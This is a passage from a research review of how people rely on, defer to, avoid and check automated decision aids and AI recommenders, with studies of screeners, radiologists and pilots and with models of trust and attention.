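Students gained more from the aid, but screeners agreed with it more often. When it raised an alarm, screeners reported a weapon 76% of the time and students 58%. When it indicated a bag was safe, screeners agreed 96% of the time and students 88%. Students were much less confident, rating their ability to find weapons at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 7.5 for screeners.

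This is poor evidence that experts deferred more, because the measure counted any agreement with the aid. The aid raised an alarm for every bag that contained a weapon, so a screener who spotted the weapon agreed with the alarm even if they did not look at the red frame. The screeners' skill could explain the whole difference in agreement. Without any aid, they reported about 28 percentage points more of the weapons than students did. With the aid, their agreement with its alarms was only 18 points higher than the students', although this figure also includes false alarms.

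The procedure also made it harder for students to follow an alarm, because they had to click on the suspicious object before they could report a bag. A student who believed an alarm but couldn't see a weapon would have had to guess where it was, unless they had chosen the cue that framed the object.

A better test of the aid's influence is how much it changed each group's general willingness to report a weapon. The aid made students and screeners more willing by similar amounts, with no significant difference between them, so neither group clearly deferred to it more on this measure.

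Three of the 15 expert screeners who had the aid kept it turned off throughout. Chavaillaz and colleagues left these three out of the agreement figures, and therefore compared all the students who had the aid with only those screeners who were willing to use it.

The researchers suggest that the screeners used the aid to confirm their own decisions, while the students used it as a guide. This is plausible, but the researchers did not ask participants how they used the aid. Their support is indirect: a weak correlation between screeners' trust and months of experience, which was not statistically significant. If the suggestion is right, the screeners wanted confirmation of their judgment about the bag, whereas L2 wanted confirmation that they had used the dashboard properly.

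Studies of other professions disagree about the effect of experience. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with a decision aid. Wrong advice reduced accuracy at every level of experience, but the least experienced radiologists were more likely to follow it. This is consistent with less skilled people deferring to the aid, but it does not show how sure any of the radiologists were that they were using it as intended.

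Jovchevski and colleagues compare this with a 1998 aviation study by Mosier and colleagues, in which experienced pilots were more prone than inexperienced ones to errors of omission. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the radiologists' errors were of commission. A person can become better at spotting bad advice and also less inclined to look for problems when the machine flags none.

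Trained professionals also follow bad advice. In a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly recommended that pilots shut down the engine that was not on fire. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

### Why the findings conflict

Experts are usually more skilled at the task than novices, but they may also know more about the aid and be more confident in their own judgement. These differences can raise or lower reliance. Skilled people agree more often with correct advice because they have also found the right answer. Knowing that an aid is good makes people more willing to follow it, while confidence in their own judgement makes them less willing.

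| Study | Skill at the task | Knowledge of the aid | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hood | Probably equal, because chance decided the groups | Advice switched format for some people | Set by the tips and test |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | Not separated from confidence | Not compared | Rated for each answer |
| Schaffer and colleagues | Tested separately | Same basic training, different versions | Claimed familiarity with the games |
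| Chavaillaz and colleagues | Much higher among screeners | Probably higher among screeners, whose workplaces often have similar aids | Much higher among screeners |

Only Hood changed how expert people felt while keeping their skill roughly equal, which makes that study more useful than its modest results might suggest. The screeners differed from the students in every column and were about 19 years older on average, so their agreement with the aid cannot show how confidence or doubt affects reliance.

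The studies also gave people different ways to respond. An unsure person in Hood's experiment could only accept or reject the recommendation, while one using the dashboard could also type a query. Some apparent deference or avoidance in a two-button experiment may therefore come from people who wanted confirmation but had no way to ask for it.

Avoidance is particularly hard to detect because people who avoid an aid, like the three screeners who turned it off, often drop out of the data. In another experiment, Hood had 124 current and former business analysts and editors count errors in a text with an AI's help. Of those who could choose how much detail the AI gave, 89% finished, compared with 45% of those who could not. The people who left may have been bored or annoyed rather than unsure, but anyone who gave up because they couldn't make sense of the AI would be missing from the experiment's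 reliance figures.

The evidence is therefore strongest for deference, but mainly among people who doubt their own answer or their knowledge of the task. Hood's second experiment suggests that an unfamiliar display can also make people who feel inexpert more willing to follow advice, though only as willing as everyone else. The dashboard study shows that some people seek confirmation, but not how many. There is little evidence of avoidance, but these studies were poorly suited to detecting it. A designer who assumes that all unsure users will respond the same way is likely to be wrong about many of them.

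### Feeling unsure and being wrong

People are often poor judges of their own competence. Schaffer and colleagues gave participants an eleven-question test on the game and its screen. Those who had claimed more familiarity with such games tended to score lower (a correlation of about −0.30) and made slightly fewer good choices. The researchers see this as illusory superiority, in which people overrate themselves because they are unaware of what they don't know. Careless answering may also have contributed, since someone who ticks high numbers without reading will appear trusting and familiar with such games, but will probably do badly on a test. The researchers removed people who gave the same answer to every question, but this would not catch everyone who answered carelessly.

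People can also misjudge how much they follow an aid. In Hood's error-counting experiment, some participants saw only the AI's count, while others saw a table of statistics from six models and the count each model gave. Those who saw only the count reported relying on the AI more (3.9 against 3.3 on a seven-point scale), but the groups did not differ significantly in how close their answers were to the AI's recommendations. Users' reports of how much they depend on a recommender may therefore reflect how the advice felt more than how they used it.

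Users can go wrong without feeling any doubt. In an experiment reported in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), some participants worked with an AI that stated more confidence than its accuracy justified, and only 26% of them noticed. They accepted wrong advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% for people whose AI stated its confidence accurately, yet they did not trust their AI significantly less. The fault was in the AI and not in how they used it, but the effect is similar to that of misreading a display, because the information looked clear and they had no reason to question it.

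Users who are wrong but unsure may ask for help, but there may be few of them. Suppose 20 of 100 new users misread a recommender's display and 30 of the 100 feel unsure. If doubt is unrelated to error, about 6 of the 20 who misread it will feel unsure, along with 24 who read it correctly. Helping everyone who feels unsure would then correct 6 of the mistakes and leave 14. It would leave even more if the people making mistakes are more confident than the rest, as Schaffer and colleagues' results suggest they may be.

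One response is to make users' self-confidence more accurate. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) recommends that designers first test how well users' confidence matches their performance, and correct it where the two differ. Correcting users' confidence helped them rely on an AI more appropriately only when the AI's stated confidence was accurate, and could lead to more mistakes when it was misleading. A user who has learned to doubt a weak answer may give it up for a worse one that the AI presents with more certainty.

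## How users divide attention between the recommendation and the evidence

A user who trusts neither their own answer nor the recommender's can look at the evidence before choosing between the two answers. In the vehicle task, this means working out both vehicles' totals within 25 seconds, while accepting Plan A without looking takes almost no time.

The controls and the user's other work also take attention away from the recommendation and the evidence. A participant trying to remember whether short bars are good is not comparing vehicles, and an operator answering a radio call may not be looking at the screen. New users have to think about the controls more than experienced users do, so they have less attention left for everything else.

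Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, measured how much attention it takes just to enter an answer. They tracked the eyes of eight doctors and medical students in Germany who were reporting on chest X-rays, with the image on one half of the screen and the report on the other. Participants looked at the report for about 11 seconds per image when they typed it in their own words, and about 5 seconds when they chose findings from menus on a form.

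The four novices, who had reported on 75 chest X-rays on average, spent more of their looking time on the image when they used the form than when they typed. The four more experienced readers, who had averaged more than 4,500, looked at the image for about as long either way. This shows that a demanding interface can draw a beginner's eyes away from the evidence, but it doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliarity, because typing takes more attention than choosing from a menu even for people who know the system well.

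### Predicting where people look

Christopher Wickens, who also helped define the four stages of automation, developed a model of how operators scan a display. Bao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Supervisors’ Visual Attention Allocation Modeling Using Hybrid Entropy*, describe it as depending on salience, effort, expectancy and value, which give the model its name, SEEV. A simple version is

attention = salience − effort + expectancy + value

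with a weight on each term. Salience is how much something stands out, and effort is how hard it is to reach or read. Expectancy is how often the user expects to find new information there, and value is how much that information matters to the task.

Suppose a recommender shows its proposal in large type in the middle of the screen and its calculations in a small panel at the side. The proposal stands out, takes one glance to read and changes with every case. The panel is less noticeable and takes several glances to read. A user who has usually found that it agrees with the proposal will not expect to learn much from it. The model predicts that this user will rarely look at the panel unless they value its contents enough to outweigh the other factors.

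Expectancy and value depend on knowledge that a new user may not have. Bao and colleagues cite Wickens's finding that a display's salience has little effect on where skilled operators look unless that salience is also meaningful. A beginner who doesn't know which parts of the screen matter may rely mainly on salience and look mostly at whatever the designer made biggest or brightest. This is an inference from the model, since Bao and colleagues tested only people who had practised the task.

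Their own model predicts how much attention each part of a screen will get. It starts with the part's importance, *V*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and assumes that people look more at parts that are important and at parts whose importance is ambiguous. It measures this ambiguity as

*h* = −*V* ln *V* − (1 − *V*) ln(1 − *V*)

which is highest when *V* is 0.5. Each part's share of attention is then proportional to

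e^*h* × (−ln(1 − *V*))

Suppose a user rates the recommendation at 0.9 and the evidence at 0.5. The formula gives about 3.19 for the recommendation and 1.39 for the evidence, so the user should spend 70% of their attention on the recommendation and 30% on the evidence. If they learned that the evidence was just as important, the split would become equal.

Bao and colleagues tested the model on 14 students who watched the speeds of four fans in a simulated subway fire and pressed a key whenever one ran too fast. They report that the students' behaviour agreed well with the model. But they had told the students how important each fan was and had them practise until they no longer needed to look at the keyboard. Someone using a recommender for the first time has to guess what is important and find the keys, so the model may describe trained supervisors better than new users.

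### Attention, complacency and automation bias

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey trace complacency and automation bias largely to attention. They point out that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Someone who only has to watch the automation has less reason to look away.

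In this account, people's attitude to automation and the aid's past reliability both incline them to leave it unwatched. Whether they do depends on their workload and their state, such as how tired they are. As their attention moves elsewhere, they look at less of the evidence or take in less of what they look at. This has no visible consequence while the aid is right, which can encourage them to check even less. When the aid is wrong, they may miss a problem it failed to flag or act on its bad advice.

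This helps explain why skilled people are also susceptible. An experienced pilot may know which instrument would reveal a bad recommendation but still not look at that instrument while dealing with something more urgent.

Parasuraman and Manzey also distinguish failing to look at evidence from looking at it without taking it in. Some people in the experiments they reviewed called up all the readings they needed to see that the automated diagnosis was wrong, but followed it anyway.

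In the vehicle task, participants could look at the evidence and still accept bad advice for several reasons. Suppose the Recommender has failed to account for the rain. One participant may look at the rain symbol while already thinking about the next mission. Another may notice the rain but subtract its effect from the score instead of adding it. A third may correctly work out that Plan A is worse but assume that the Recommender has information they lack.

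The third participant's doubt about correct use matters because users who suspect they are misreading the display can dismiss any conflict between it and the recommendation as their own mistake. None of the studies here tested this, but if it happens, some unsure users check carefully and gain nothing from it.

The fuller display in the 2024 vehicle experiment did not reduce misuse. Participants may have ignored the extra detail, or looked at it and missed the fault, but it is impossible to tell which from error counts alone.

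### When checking is worth the effort

Not checking is sometimes sensible. An operator who looks away from a nearly perfect aid to deal with an emergency is probably using their attention well. The following rule is a rough way to decide whether a check is worthwhile. Like the earlier rule for following advice, it is an illustration devised for this report.

Let *a* be the accuracy the user believes the aid has, *d* the chance that checking will correct an error if there is one, and *L* the loss from an error. The user should check when

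(1 − *a*)*dL*

is greater than the cost of checking, measured in the same units as the loss. The rule assumes that checking never leads the user to reject correct advice.

Suppose a check catches an error with probability *d* = 0.8, and users lose 10 points for an uncaught error and 1 point for each check. A user who believes the aid is right 90% of the time expects a check to save 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.8 points, which is less than the 1 point deducted for checking, so they skip it. A user who believes the aid is right 74% of the time expects a check to save 0.26 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.08 points, so they check.

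The 74% figure is the effective accuracy from the earlier example of a user who was unsure whether they were using the recommender correctly. So this kind of doubt can be a good reason to check.

However, someone who is unsure how to use a recommender may also be unsure how to check it. If *d* falls to 0.3 for the second user, the expected saving is 0.26 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.78 points, and the check is no longer worth making. This user trusts the recommender less than the first user does but has no good way to test it. A supervisor who saw the user accept advice without checking might wrongly think they trusted it too much.

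A heavy workload can have the same effect because checking means neglecting another task. If that neglect loses 3 points, even the user who knows how to check should skip the check.

The rule shows whether a check makes sense given what the user believes, but complacency depends on the aid's actual error rate. If the aid is right only 75% of the time, a check would save the first user 0.25 × 0.8 × 10 = 2 points on average, so that user is complacent in skipping the check without realising it.

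Checking can also make things worse. For example, a participant in the vehicle task might find a harmless error in the Recommender's calculations and reject a good plan because of it. For the user who believes the aid is right 74% of the time and knows how to check, a 15% chance of rejecting correct advice after a check would reduce the expected saving from 2.08 points to 0.97, which is slightly too little to justify checking.

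### Checking an AI's answers against a video

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) recorded whether people consulted the source of an answer or only an AI. They asked 917 people in the US and UK questions about the Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the Titan submersible. Each person completed three rounds of three questions, with three YouTube videos available in each round. Some had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI with access to the videos. For some of those with the AI, its answers were accurate in the first two rounds and plausible but wrong in the third.

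The experiment varied the AI's presence, its honesty, and the length of the videos, but not how sure participants were that they were using the AI properly. Participants could choose what to watch and whether to ask the AI.

People without an AI watched the relevant part of the video before 75% of their answers. People with an AI asked it without watching the relevant part before 42% of their answers, and watched the relevant part without asking it before another 26%. They fact-checked the AI, by asking it first and then watching the relevant part, before 8% of answers with short videos and 10% with long ones when it was accurate, and before 16% and 14% when it was misleading.

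The table gives the percentage of correct answers for long videos (one to five minutes). Some figures come from adding or subtracting the differences that Møller and colleagues report.

| AI available | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 50% |
| Accurate AI | 93% | 85% |
| Misleading AI | 81% | About 20% |

Among people who had not watched the relevant part, those who relied on the misleading AI did worse than those who had no AI. They seemed not to notice, as average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 with no AI, an accurate AI or a misleading AI.

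Watching the relevant part of the video did not fully protect people from the misleading AI. Those with the AI were right 81% of the time after watching that part, compared with 86% for those with no AI. With short videos, the gap was about nine percentage points. Some people may have seen the evidence but believed the AI instead. But Møller and colleagues counted a passage as watched if more than half of it had played, so others may have missed the crucial moment or not been listening.

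People were less clearly wrong to skip the video. With the accurate AI, those who watched the relevant part gave about 8 more correct answers per 100 than those who didn't. If watching caused the whole difference, it was worthwhile only if a wrong answer was more than about 12 times as bad for them as having to watch. With the misleading AI, the difference was about 61 answers per 100, so a wrong answer had to be only about 1.6 times as bad. These estimates are rough because people who chose to watch may have been more careful in other ways.

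Participants had no warning that the AI would change. Møller and colleagues paid them for their time, so a wrong answer may have had little consequence for them. Relying on the AI could have been reasonable in the first two rounds and still have left them vulnerable to being misled in the third. Møller and colleagues caution that their results reflect trust built by earlier helpful answers, so people given a misleading AI from the start might behave differently.

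### Where people look when they use an aid

The video study recorded what people played, but not where they looked. Eye trackers use a camera to estimate where a person's gaze falls on a screen. They record fixations, when the eyes stay roughly still, and saccades, the quick movements between them. Researchers often add up the durations of the fixations on one area to find out how long someone looked at it.

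Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, 2026) tracked three radiologists' eye movements as they looked for lung nodules in 180 chest X-rays. In the first session, boxes marked suspicious areas. The radiologists believed the boxes came from an AI, but the researchers had arranged them to be right on 80% of the images with nodules and 80% of those without. At least two weeks later, the radiologists read the same images without boxes.

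On the 96 images where a box correctly marked a nodule, the radiologists first looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner than they did without the box. They also looked at it for 1.3 seconds longer in total, viewed about 10 percentage points more of the lungs, and spent 4.9 seconds longer per image. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this as finding the nodule quickly and then verifying it thoroughly.

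This suggests that a recommendation can lead people to look at more of the evidence. But the session with boxes always came first, so the radiologists may have been faster in the second partly because they were used to the task or remembered some of the images. A mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, which Matsumoto and colleagues cite, found only part of this pattern. With AI support, readers looked longer at suspicious areas but covered less of the breast, and their accuracy improved.

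The three radiologists also used the boxes very differently. One adopted 8 of the 12 boxes that wrongly marked a healthy lung, while the other two adopted one each. On 12 images that had a nodule but no boxes, the same radiologist gave 2 correct answers in the first session and 8 in the second. This radiologist seems to have taken the lack of a box to mean that there was nothing to find.

On the images with correct boxes, this radiologist typically spent about 5 seconds and looked at 53% of the lungs, while the others spent 13 to 15 seconds and looked at 74% to 86%. That fits the idea that people who look at less evidence are more vulnerable to an aid's mistakes. But without boxes, this radiologist was also the quickest and looked at the least of the lungs, so the boxes did not create the habit. This is also only one person, and their gaze on one set of images may not explain their errors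 on another.

Khoobi and colleagues also tested whether an AI's suggestions changed where people looked. The readers filled in an empty form in one session, and in another they were given a form that an AI had already filled in, whose answers they could change. The AI's suggestions reduced the average time per X-ray from 37 seconds to 25, but did not significantly change any measure of gaze. The readers looked at the image for 3.7 seconds less on average, which could be due to chance, but with only eight readers the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on gaze.

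The readers did not accept everything the AI suggested. Khoobi and colleagues measured agreement with a panel of experts on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The readers scored 0.60 with the empty form and 0.71 with the AI's suggestions, while the AI scored 0.81 by itself. Khoobi and colleagues see this as evidence that readers engaged critically with the suggestions. But looking at the evidence helps only if the user can tell which suggestions are wrong, and these readers' changes made the reports less accurate on balance.

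The aid's reliability can also affect where people look. Rogers and Khasawneh (2019), in *Understanding Reliance and Trust in Decision Aids for UAV Target Identification*, asked 30 students to find red dots in camera views from uncrewed aircraft while answering questions from ground control. An aid in a separate part of the screen alerted them to possible targets. It detected 90% of targets for some students and 50% for others. In early results from missions with four aircraft, students with the less reliable aid trusted it less and spent significantly longer looking at the camera views.

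The checking rule would predict this, because looking at the evidence is more worthwhile when the aid is less accurate. But Rogers and Khasawneh had also told one group that their aircraft had new sensors and the other that theirs were old or worn out. The students may have been responding to the description, the mistakes they saw, or both.

### What a long look can mean

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) point out in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that trust is not directly observable, so researchers must infer it from what people say, what they do or how their bodies respond. Gaze is an attractive measure because an eye tracker can record it continuously without interrupting the task. But researchers have interpreted similar gaze behaviour in different ways. Matsumoto and colleagues thought that a longer look at a nodule meant the radiologist was verifying it, while Rogers and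 Khasawneh took longer looks at the camera views as a sign that students were relying less on the aid.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, suggest instead that long fixations often reflect confidence in a system, while frequent eye movements suggest doubt about its reliability. They asked people to watch a map of moving targets and decide whether to accept a system's alarms. Before each session, they told participants the system's reliability, which ranged from 50% to 90%. They then trained a computer program to classify, from ten people's eye movements, whether each person trusted the system too little, too much or about the right amount.

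The program identified 88% of the cases of too little trust but only 51% of the cases of too much trust, which matter most for preventing complacency. It relied most on how long people spent moving their eyes and how that time compared with the time they spent fixating.

The way Wang and colleagues defined these cases also has problems. Participants rated their trust after every six alarms, and a mathematical model estimated it in between, so many of the trust scores that the program learned to predict were estimates. The researchers then compared each score with the system's reliability, so someone with a steady score of 75 out of 100 would count as trusting a 70% reliable system too much and an 80% reliable system too little. The program may therefore have learned how people's eyes move when a system works badly, as well as how much they trust it.

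A participant in the vehicle task who looks at the Recommender's graph for a long time may distrust the plan, be confused by the bars or, as a new user, still be learning how to read them. A participant who distrusts the plan is checking the recommendation, but one who is confused or still learning may not have started checking it.

In most of these studies, the researchers tried to remove the effects of unfamiliarity before they began measuring. Wang and colleagues gave people ten minutes of practice partly for this reason, and Matsumoto and colleagues gave the radiologists ten practice images. Khoobi and colleagues included three X-rays at the start of every session to let readers get used to the set-up, then discarded them. This makes sense for studying how people normally work, but an unsure user may look at the controls most during those discarded X-rays.

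An eye tracker attached to a screen can also miss people looking away for help, an obvious sign of doubt. Khoobi and colleagues left a sheet of instructions beside the keyboard, where their tracker could not record gaze. Wang and colleagues filled gaps in their raw gaze data with the last recorded position, so a glance at a manual could look like a steady gaze at the screen.

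## How reliance and checking change with experience

A few practice cases may be enough to learn where the controls are, but not how often a recommender is wrong. In the vehicle task, the Recommender was wrong on a quarter of missions, so after ten missions one participant could easily have seen one mistake and another four. Their conclusions also depend on what they believed beforehand, and someone who never finds out which recommendations were wrong can't conclude much.

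### Estimating reliability from outcomes

Statisticians often use a Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), to describe a belief about an unknown percentage. For a recommender, *a* and *b* work like counts of the right and wrong recommendations a user has seen, including imaginary ones that stand for what they believed at the start. The user's estimate of its reliability is then

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

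Each right recommendation adds 1 to *a*, and each wrong one adds 1 to *b*.

Suppose three people see a recommender make a mistake. A newcomer has no idea how good it is and starts from a Beta(1,1) prior. A colleague has heard that it is right 90% of the time but has little evidence for this, and starts from Beta(9,1). A regular user has seen it get 90 cases right and 10 wrong, which gives Beta(90,10).

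| User | Estimate at first | After one mistake | After nine more right recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Colleague, Beta(9,1) | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Regular user, Beta(90,10) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The colleague and the regular user began with the same estimate, but the mistake lowered the colleague's by eight percentage points and the regular user's by one. So a new user who reacts strongly to an early mistake may be reasonable, because they have less other evidence about the recommender.

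### What users can't learn without feedback

A user who accepts a recommendation without checking it, and never hears how the decision turned out, doesn't learn whether the recommendation was right. After a thousand such cases, the recommender may feel very familiar, but the user's estimate of its accuracy should be the same as on the first day.

Partial feedback can be worse than none because it can mislead users about how reliable a recommender is. Suppose a recommender is right 90% of the time, but the user learns of only one in five of its mistakes. In 100 cases, the user will hear of about two mistakes, and if they count everything else as a success, they will estimate its reliability at 98%. Someone who checks only the recommendations that look odd may instead underestimate its reliability, because those are probably wrong more often than average.

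Users who work out their own answer first may judge the recommender by how often it agrees with them. Suppose the user is right 70% of the time when choosing between two options, the recommender is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right in 63% of cases and both wrong in 3%, so they will agree in 66%. A user who blamed the recommender for every disagreement would think it was right only 66% of the time.

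This could be one reason people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) suggests they may also do so because they expect automation to be flawless.

When a user operates the recommender incorrectly, the outcomes they see reflect their own mistakes as well as the recommender's. If they misread its display for the first 50 cases and then learn to read it, their counts of right and wrong outcomes from those cases will make the recommender look worse than it is, so they would do better to start counting again.

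### How people's estimates move

*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues as evidence that people learn from experience but are often slow to adjust when an aid's reliability changes. In these experiments, undergraduates sorted vessels on a map into six types with an aid's help. After each vessel, they learned the correct answer and then estimated the chance that the aid's next classification would be right. In most conditions, the aid's reliability changed without warning, for example from 90% to 30% and back.

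Participants' estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability but did not reach it. The latest outcome influenced their estimates especially strongly, which psychologists call a recency effect. The Beta calculation can't produce this effect, because it gives a mistake made today the same weight as one made a hundred cases ago.

A later analysis of data from 240 of these participants tested several other ways in which people might learn. One was the delta rule, in which the user moves their estimate part of the way towards each new outcome:

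new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *α* sets how fast the user learns. With *α* at 0.1, one mistake by the aid lowers the user's estimate of its accuracy from 0.90 to 0.81, regardless of how many cases the user has seen.

In the account that fitted best in seven of the eight conditions, each person has a slow estimate and a fast one. They normally use the slow estimate, but switch to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold. Suppose both estimates start at 0.90, *α* is 0.05 for the slow one and 0.4 for the fast one, and the threshold is 0.3. A mistake lowers the slow estimate to 0.86 and the fast one to 0.54, so the person reports 0.54. If the next recommendation is right, the fast estimate rises to 0.72, the gap shrinks to 0.14, and the person goes back to the slow estimate, now 0.86.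 Confidence therefore drops briefly after one mistake and for longer after a run of them.

People varied a great deal. Among participants whose answers clearly fit one account best, the Beta calculation best described at most 9% in any condition. An account with no learning best described between 7% and 47%. Some of the people it described may not have been trying, and the slider reset to 50% before each answer, which may have pulled estimates towards the middle.

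The Beta calculation is therefore better for judging people's estimates than for describing how they reach them. But it assumes that the aid's reliability never changes. If a software update or bad weather could make the aid worse, it is sensible to give recent mistakes more weight.

People's estimates of an aid's reliability can also follow changes in that reliability and still be wrong. Someone who always guesses 15 points too low will notice that one aid is better than another, but will underrate both. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) therefore examines how sensitive people's estimates are to an aid's reliability and how well calibrated they are, while varying how much people use the aid and how noticeable its errors are.

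### Noticing that an aid has got worse

An aid can become less reliable without warning its users. Tan and colleagues examined how large a drop has to be before people report it. They used data from their earlier experiment, in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches. Each person worked through 12 scenarios. In a training phase, usually of 60 trials, they first saw an aid that was right either 75% or 90% of the time. Over the next 100 trials, the aid's reliability either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower, and participants pressed a "Failure" button if they decided it had declined.

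The table shows the chance that a typical participant had pressed the button by the end of the 100 trials, as estimated by the statistical model that Tan and colleagues fitted to the data.

| Fall in reliability | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

Tan and colleagues summarise these results by how far an aid's reliability had to fall to give a 50% chance of a report. By the end, this was 2.5 points for the aid that started at 75% and 4.6 points for the one that started at 90%. They suggest that people who have seen a very reliable aid tend to dismiss its early errors as chance.

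But the table shows that people with the 75% aid were also more likely to report a decline that hadn't happened. Their threshold was lower partly because they were more willing to press the button. People with the 90% aid were better at telling a real decline from none, perhaps because the change was easier to see. A fall from 90% to 80% doubles the number of errors, while a fall from 75% to 65% increases it by 40%.

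Participants needed time to notice a small decline in the aid's accuracy, as anyone would, because chance can produce similar results over a few trials. An aid that stays 90% accurate has about a 13% chance of making four or more mistakes in 20 trials, and four is the average for an aid that is 80% accurate. Over 100 trials, the 90% accurate aid has only about a 1 in 500 chance of making 20 or more mistakes. In Tan and colleagues' model, accuracy must fall by about 16 to 18 points for a 50% chance that a participant reports the decline after 20 trials. This estimate is rough because they tested no declines larger than 10 points.

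These participants knew that the aid might get worse and had a button for reporting a decline. A user who isn't looking for a decline would probably take longer to notice one.

### First failures and later ones

People who have already seen an aid fail seem less likely to follow its next mistake. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports an experiment on this from the Berlin Institute of Technology. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) evidently describes the same experiment alongside another, because the 88 participants and the results match. The two reports of it therefore count as one piece of evidence.

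The participants were engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, such as an oxygen valve, a red warning light came on and an aid proposed a diagnosis. If the student confirmed it, the aid also carried out the repair. To check the diagnosis first, the student had to click on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which showed its reading for ten seconds, so the researchers could record which readings each student opened. The students also had to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

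These students had learned to diagnose faults by hand and passed a test before they first used the aid. The researchers told them that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them always to check its diagnoses.

The researchers then split the students into four groups of 22. Two groups received five correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end of the session, and the other two received 20. In each pair, one group also saw a wrong diagnosis at the start. The experiment therefore varied how long people had used the aid and whether they had seen it fail, but not how sure they were of using it correctly.

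The table shows how many students accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end.

| Correct diagnoses beforehand | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Of the students who had never seen the aid fail, 20% accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 5% of those who had. This difference was statistically significant, but it rests on only 11 errors. With one more error among the students who had seen a failure, it would not have been significant at the usual threshold.

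A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students more likely to accept the wrong one. Among those who had seen no earlier failure, fewer accepted it after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5, although the numbers are too small to conclude that the longer run helped. If complacency grew steadily with every success, the opposite pattern would be more likely.

The students rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale, and the researchers tracked these ratings in the two groups that had the longer session. Both groups began with fairly high trust. Among students who saw no early failure, trust rose during the first three half-hour blocks, then fell to slightly below its starting level after the wrong diagnosis at the end.

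An early failure lowered trust sharply, and the drop was still visible after five correct diagnoses. Trust then recovered slowly but never reached the other group's level. The failure at the end lowered it again, but by less than the early one. Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one failure. In the Beta example, someone whose estimate of reliability started at 0.90 needed nine, but trust does not necessarily change at the same rate as that estimate.

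Checking changed less than trust after the early failure. Students who had seen the failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to test the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others. This difference lasted throughout the session, even as trust recovered, so a supervisor who only asked students how much they trusted the aid would have missed the lasting effect on their checking.

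The difference in checking was also small compared with the difference in errors. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 6 had not opened all the readings they needed, but the other 5 had. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown, 4 of these 5 could not correctly say. Three reported that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis had been right, but it was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and that student could not explain why.

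By contrast, only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis failed to recall all the necessary readings. The early failure may therefore have made students pay more attention to what they opened, as well as open slightly more. This fits the attentional account of automation bias. However, the researchers asked about the readings only at the end, so they could not compare attention before and after the failure.

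### Wrong advice compared with an aid that stops working

An aid can also fail by giving no advice. The other experiment that Manzey and colleagues reported in 2012 included both kinds of failure. They divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group worked by hand throughout. Another had an aid that gave a diagnosis, a third had one that also listed actions, and the fourth had one that also carried out those actions.

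The session had five 40-minute blocks. Everyone worked by hand in the first block. The aided groups then had their aids for three blocks and worked without them in the last. The aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly before giving a wrong diagnosis.

The wrong diagnosis misled 18 of the 42 students who had an aid, whereas 13 of the 14 who worked by hand diagnosed the same fault correctly. The type of aid made no significant difference.

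When the aids were no longer available, the students coped better. They diagnosed faults about as accurately as in the first block, when they got 81% to 86% right, and did so faster. The only sign of lost skill was that students whose aid had carried out the repairs for them were slightly worse than in the first block at keeping the oxygen level stable during a fault, while the other aided students improved. Manzey and colleagues describe this as weak evidence.

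Users can easily tell when an aid is missing and they have to do the work themselves, but they can't tell a wrong diagnosis from a right one without comparing it with the readings. However, these students had learned to work by hand and had practised for 40 minutes just before using the aid. A user who has only worked with a recommender might find its absence much harder to deal with.

The aids still reduced errors overall. During the three aided blocks, students with an aid got nearly all the other diagnoses right, while those without one got about 91% right. Over all 19 faults, that is roughly 0.4 wrong diagnoses per person with an aid and 1.7 without. The aid prevented about four errors for each one it caused, so whether it was worth having depends on how serious each error was.

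This experiment also shows that checking can become more selective with practice. Over the three aided blocks, students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening about 93.5% of the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues see this as a sensible improvement. Someone who only counted how many readings each student opened might have mistaken it for growing complacency.

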